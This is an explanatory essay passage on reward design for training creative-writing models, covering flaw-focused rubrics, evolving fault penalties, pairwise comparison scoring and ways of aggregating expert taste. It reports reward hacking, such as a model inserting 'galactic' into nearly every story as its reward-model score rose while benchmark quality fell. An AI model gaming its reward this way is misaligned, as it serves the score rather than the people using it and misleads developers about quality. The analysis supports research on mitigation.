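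This is good evidence that flaw-focused criteria separate texts better, but not that experts agree on them. Random scores would also separate eight scripts nearly every time. The gains on new requests rule out criteria that arbitrary, but the same model wrote the criteria and awarded the final scores. Oddly, the trained model also scored well above Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite having only four billion parameters.

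Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts. A majority preferred the flaw-focused version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13. The students did not compare flaw-focused with merit-focused scripts, so the difference between 3.82 and 1.98 depends entirely on GPT-5.4's judgment.

Whether a criterion describes a flaw or a merit is also partly a matter of wording. The judge sorted the flaw-focused replacements by subject, and about 60% concerned concrete detail, progression, or how a scene served the story, which a criterion could just as easily have described as merits. Telling a judge to deduct points for a missing payoff may simply make it stricter than telling it to award points for a good payoff.

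### Penalizing faults as they appear

A developer can also keep a general measure of quality and subtract points for faults that emerge during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version of this Dynalize. For a story $y$ written in answer to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

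where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds fault $j$ in the story and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the cost of each fault, which they set at 0.5.

The reward model came from *LitBench* (Fein et al., 2026), whose trained models matched people's choices between stories 78% of the time. In this type of model, a half-point lead means a reader has about a 62% chance of preferring the higher-scoring story, and one fault is enough to cancel that lead.

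The list of faults started empty. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large model, read 32 recent stories and looked for bad habits in the ones the reward model favored. It could add at most one fault to the list each time. A fault came off the list when none of the current stories contained it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 200 steps with and without the penalties and tested it on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark.

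| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score during training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final benchmark score | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. With penalties, the stories scored lower on the reward model and higher on the benchmark.

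The benchmark somewhat favors this method because nine of its 22 criteria are faults. GLM 5.2 was also both the fault-finder and the benchmark's judge. Scores from two other judges showed the same pattern in counseling conversations, the study's other task, so the result is less likely to reflect only GLM 5.2's preferences.

An editor who read a single space opera would have no reason to object to the word "galactic". The fault is the sameness of the output as a whole, which nobody can see by marking stories one at a time. Studies of expert agreement on flawed spans therefore don't measure one of the worst faults that training produces.

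Several items on the final list also penalize devices that good writers use. One applies to stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain, and another to stories whose whole world is a metaphor for a human emotion. Both devices may have become tiresome habits in this model's stories. But the judge deducts half a point even when the refrain works, so the penalties reduce one kind of repetition but may also remove some worthwhile variety.

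### Why no list is complete

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can list what an answer should include but can't list all the ways it might go wrong. They classified about 13,000 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% went to absence criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

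The resulting longer answers were worse in most other respects. In the medical run with the stronger checker, three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model improved on completeness but lost almost three points out of seven on conciseness. These results are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and none of the tasks involved writing fiction.

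This is an argument for penalizing flaws, because rubrics neglect them, but also against expecting any list of them to be enough. On the counseling task, Baldo and colleagues added 15,000 examples of the faults they had found to the reward model's training data and started again. The new reward model was no harder to exploit, and the counseling model developed mostly different faults. An editor's list from 2024 would likewise describe the faults of 2024 models and could miss those of later ones.

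Mahmoud and colleagues' contrast fits medicine better than fiction, where both kinds of list are incomplete. A doctor can list the side effects an answer should mention, but nobody can list the images that would make a story surprising.

Another weakness of a list made up only of flaws is that a blank page has none of them. The easiest way to avoid clichés is to write less, so the reward needs at least some criteria for what the text should contain. Tian and colleagues included one in every rubric, a fixed check on how much content the script had.

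### Scoring stories that have no listed flaws

Comparing stories with one another avoids saturation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's score is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Some story always wins, so the scores can differ no matter how good all eight are.

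They also added criteria one at a time, every 100 steps, because of what happened when they trained models on a single criterion, such as coherent plotting. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Removing flaws may therefore improve the writing for a while and then start to harm it, even before scores on the criterion stop rising.

With both changes, the stories were still improving after 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred them to the original model's stories in 70.5% of comparisons. The model's word choices kept 93% of their original entropy, a measure of unpredictability, compared with 73% under a fixed rubric. Entropy is only a rough measure of variety, since a model could vary its wording and still set every story in space.

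A judge that must choose between two equally good stories will choose by its own taste. Comparing stories lets training continue, but it doesn't make the training signal more reliable. Once the obvious faults are gone, a developer still has to decide whose preferences should count.

**Averaging experts.** An average over several experts is more reliable than one opinion, but the story with the highest average may be nobody's favorite. Suppose one editor likes plain prose and another likes ornate prose, and both score three stories that have none of the listed flaws. The scores are invented.

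| Story | Editor who likes plain prose | Editor who likes ornate prose | Average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 3 | 6 | −0.71 |
| Ornate | 3 | 9 | 6 | −0.71 |
| In between | 7 | 7 | 7 | +1.41 |

Training on the average makes both editors' favorites less likely and the compromise story more likely. If both editors had given the compromise story a 5, training would have had the opposite effect. So averaging reduces variety most where a safe compromise exists, and competent, inoffensive prose is usually available as one.

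**Modeling groups or individual readers.** A separate reward for each taste would keep both the plain and the ornate story. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a model to each reader's choices and grouped readers by the text features that best predicted those choices. It found two groups, one mostly of general readers and the other mostly of critics and other experts, with literature students spread across both. Two groups are probably too few for this purpose, since Diederich and colleagues found five.

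Modeling individuals requires data that record who made each choice. *PREFINE* (2025), which writes a rubric for each user, draws on two such datasets. One records which of two plots a reader preferred on criteria such as surprise or a satisfying ending, and the other contains film reviews with ratings. The method infers each person's taste from only four past judgments, which is very little evidence.

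However, when people choose between short pieces of creative writing, models can predict an individual's choices about 76% of the time and a group's collective choices about 68% of the time. Readers' stated preferences are much less useful for predicting their choices. Rewards based on an individual's choices increase variety between readers but may reduce it for each reader, since someone who once preferred an ornate story could keep getting ornate stories.

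Experts can also correct the judge during training, as the stories change. When Ye and Benton trained the small model's judge on the stronger model's written critiques, they recovered about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training needed. But a judge that learned only from the expert's scores, without the critiques, began to mislead the training within 200 steps of every update.

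Even the version that needed the fewest critiques began with 3,000, which would take a human expert 1,000 hours to write at 20 minutes each. The method also reproduces one expert's taste, and it reduces variety even when the judge applies that expert's standards perfectly. Training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the stories so alike that Ye and Benton had to choose by hand when to stop training.

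A developer could penalize the agreed flaws and give equal scores wherever experts disagree. Training would then favor neither the plain story nor the ornate one, so the model would keep whatever variety it had before but get no better at either style.

Leaving merit unscored doesn't fully protect it, though. In their study of shared preferences, Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a preference model gave to stated criteria, the more it lost the preferences nobody had managed to state, but the reverse did not happen. Stated criteria missed the most when a work was novel, clearly written or surprising. These models predicted preferences rather than writing stories, but a writing model trained only on a list of flaws may lose something similar.

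The right choice may depend on whether the experts would disagree in the same way again. If the two editors reread the stories a month later and gave the same scores, their disagreement is a matter of taste, and a model could learn each editor's taste from a separate reward. If their scores changed, a model rewarded on a single reading would partly learn the editors' mood and attention that day, and it would be better to give no reward.
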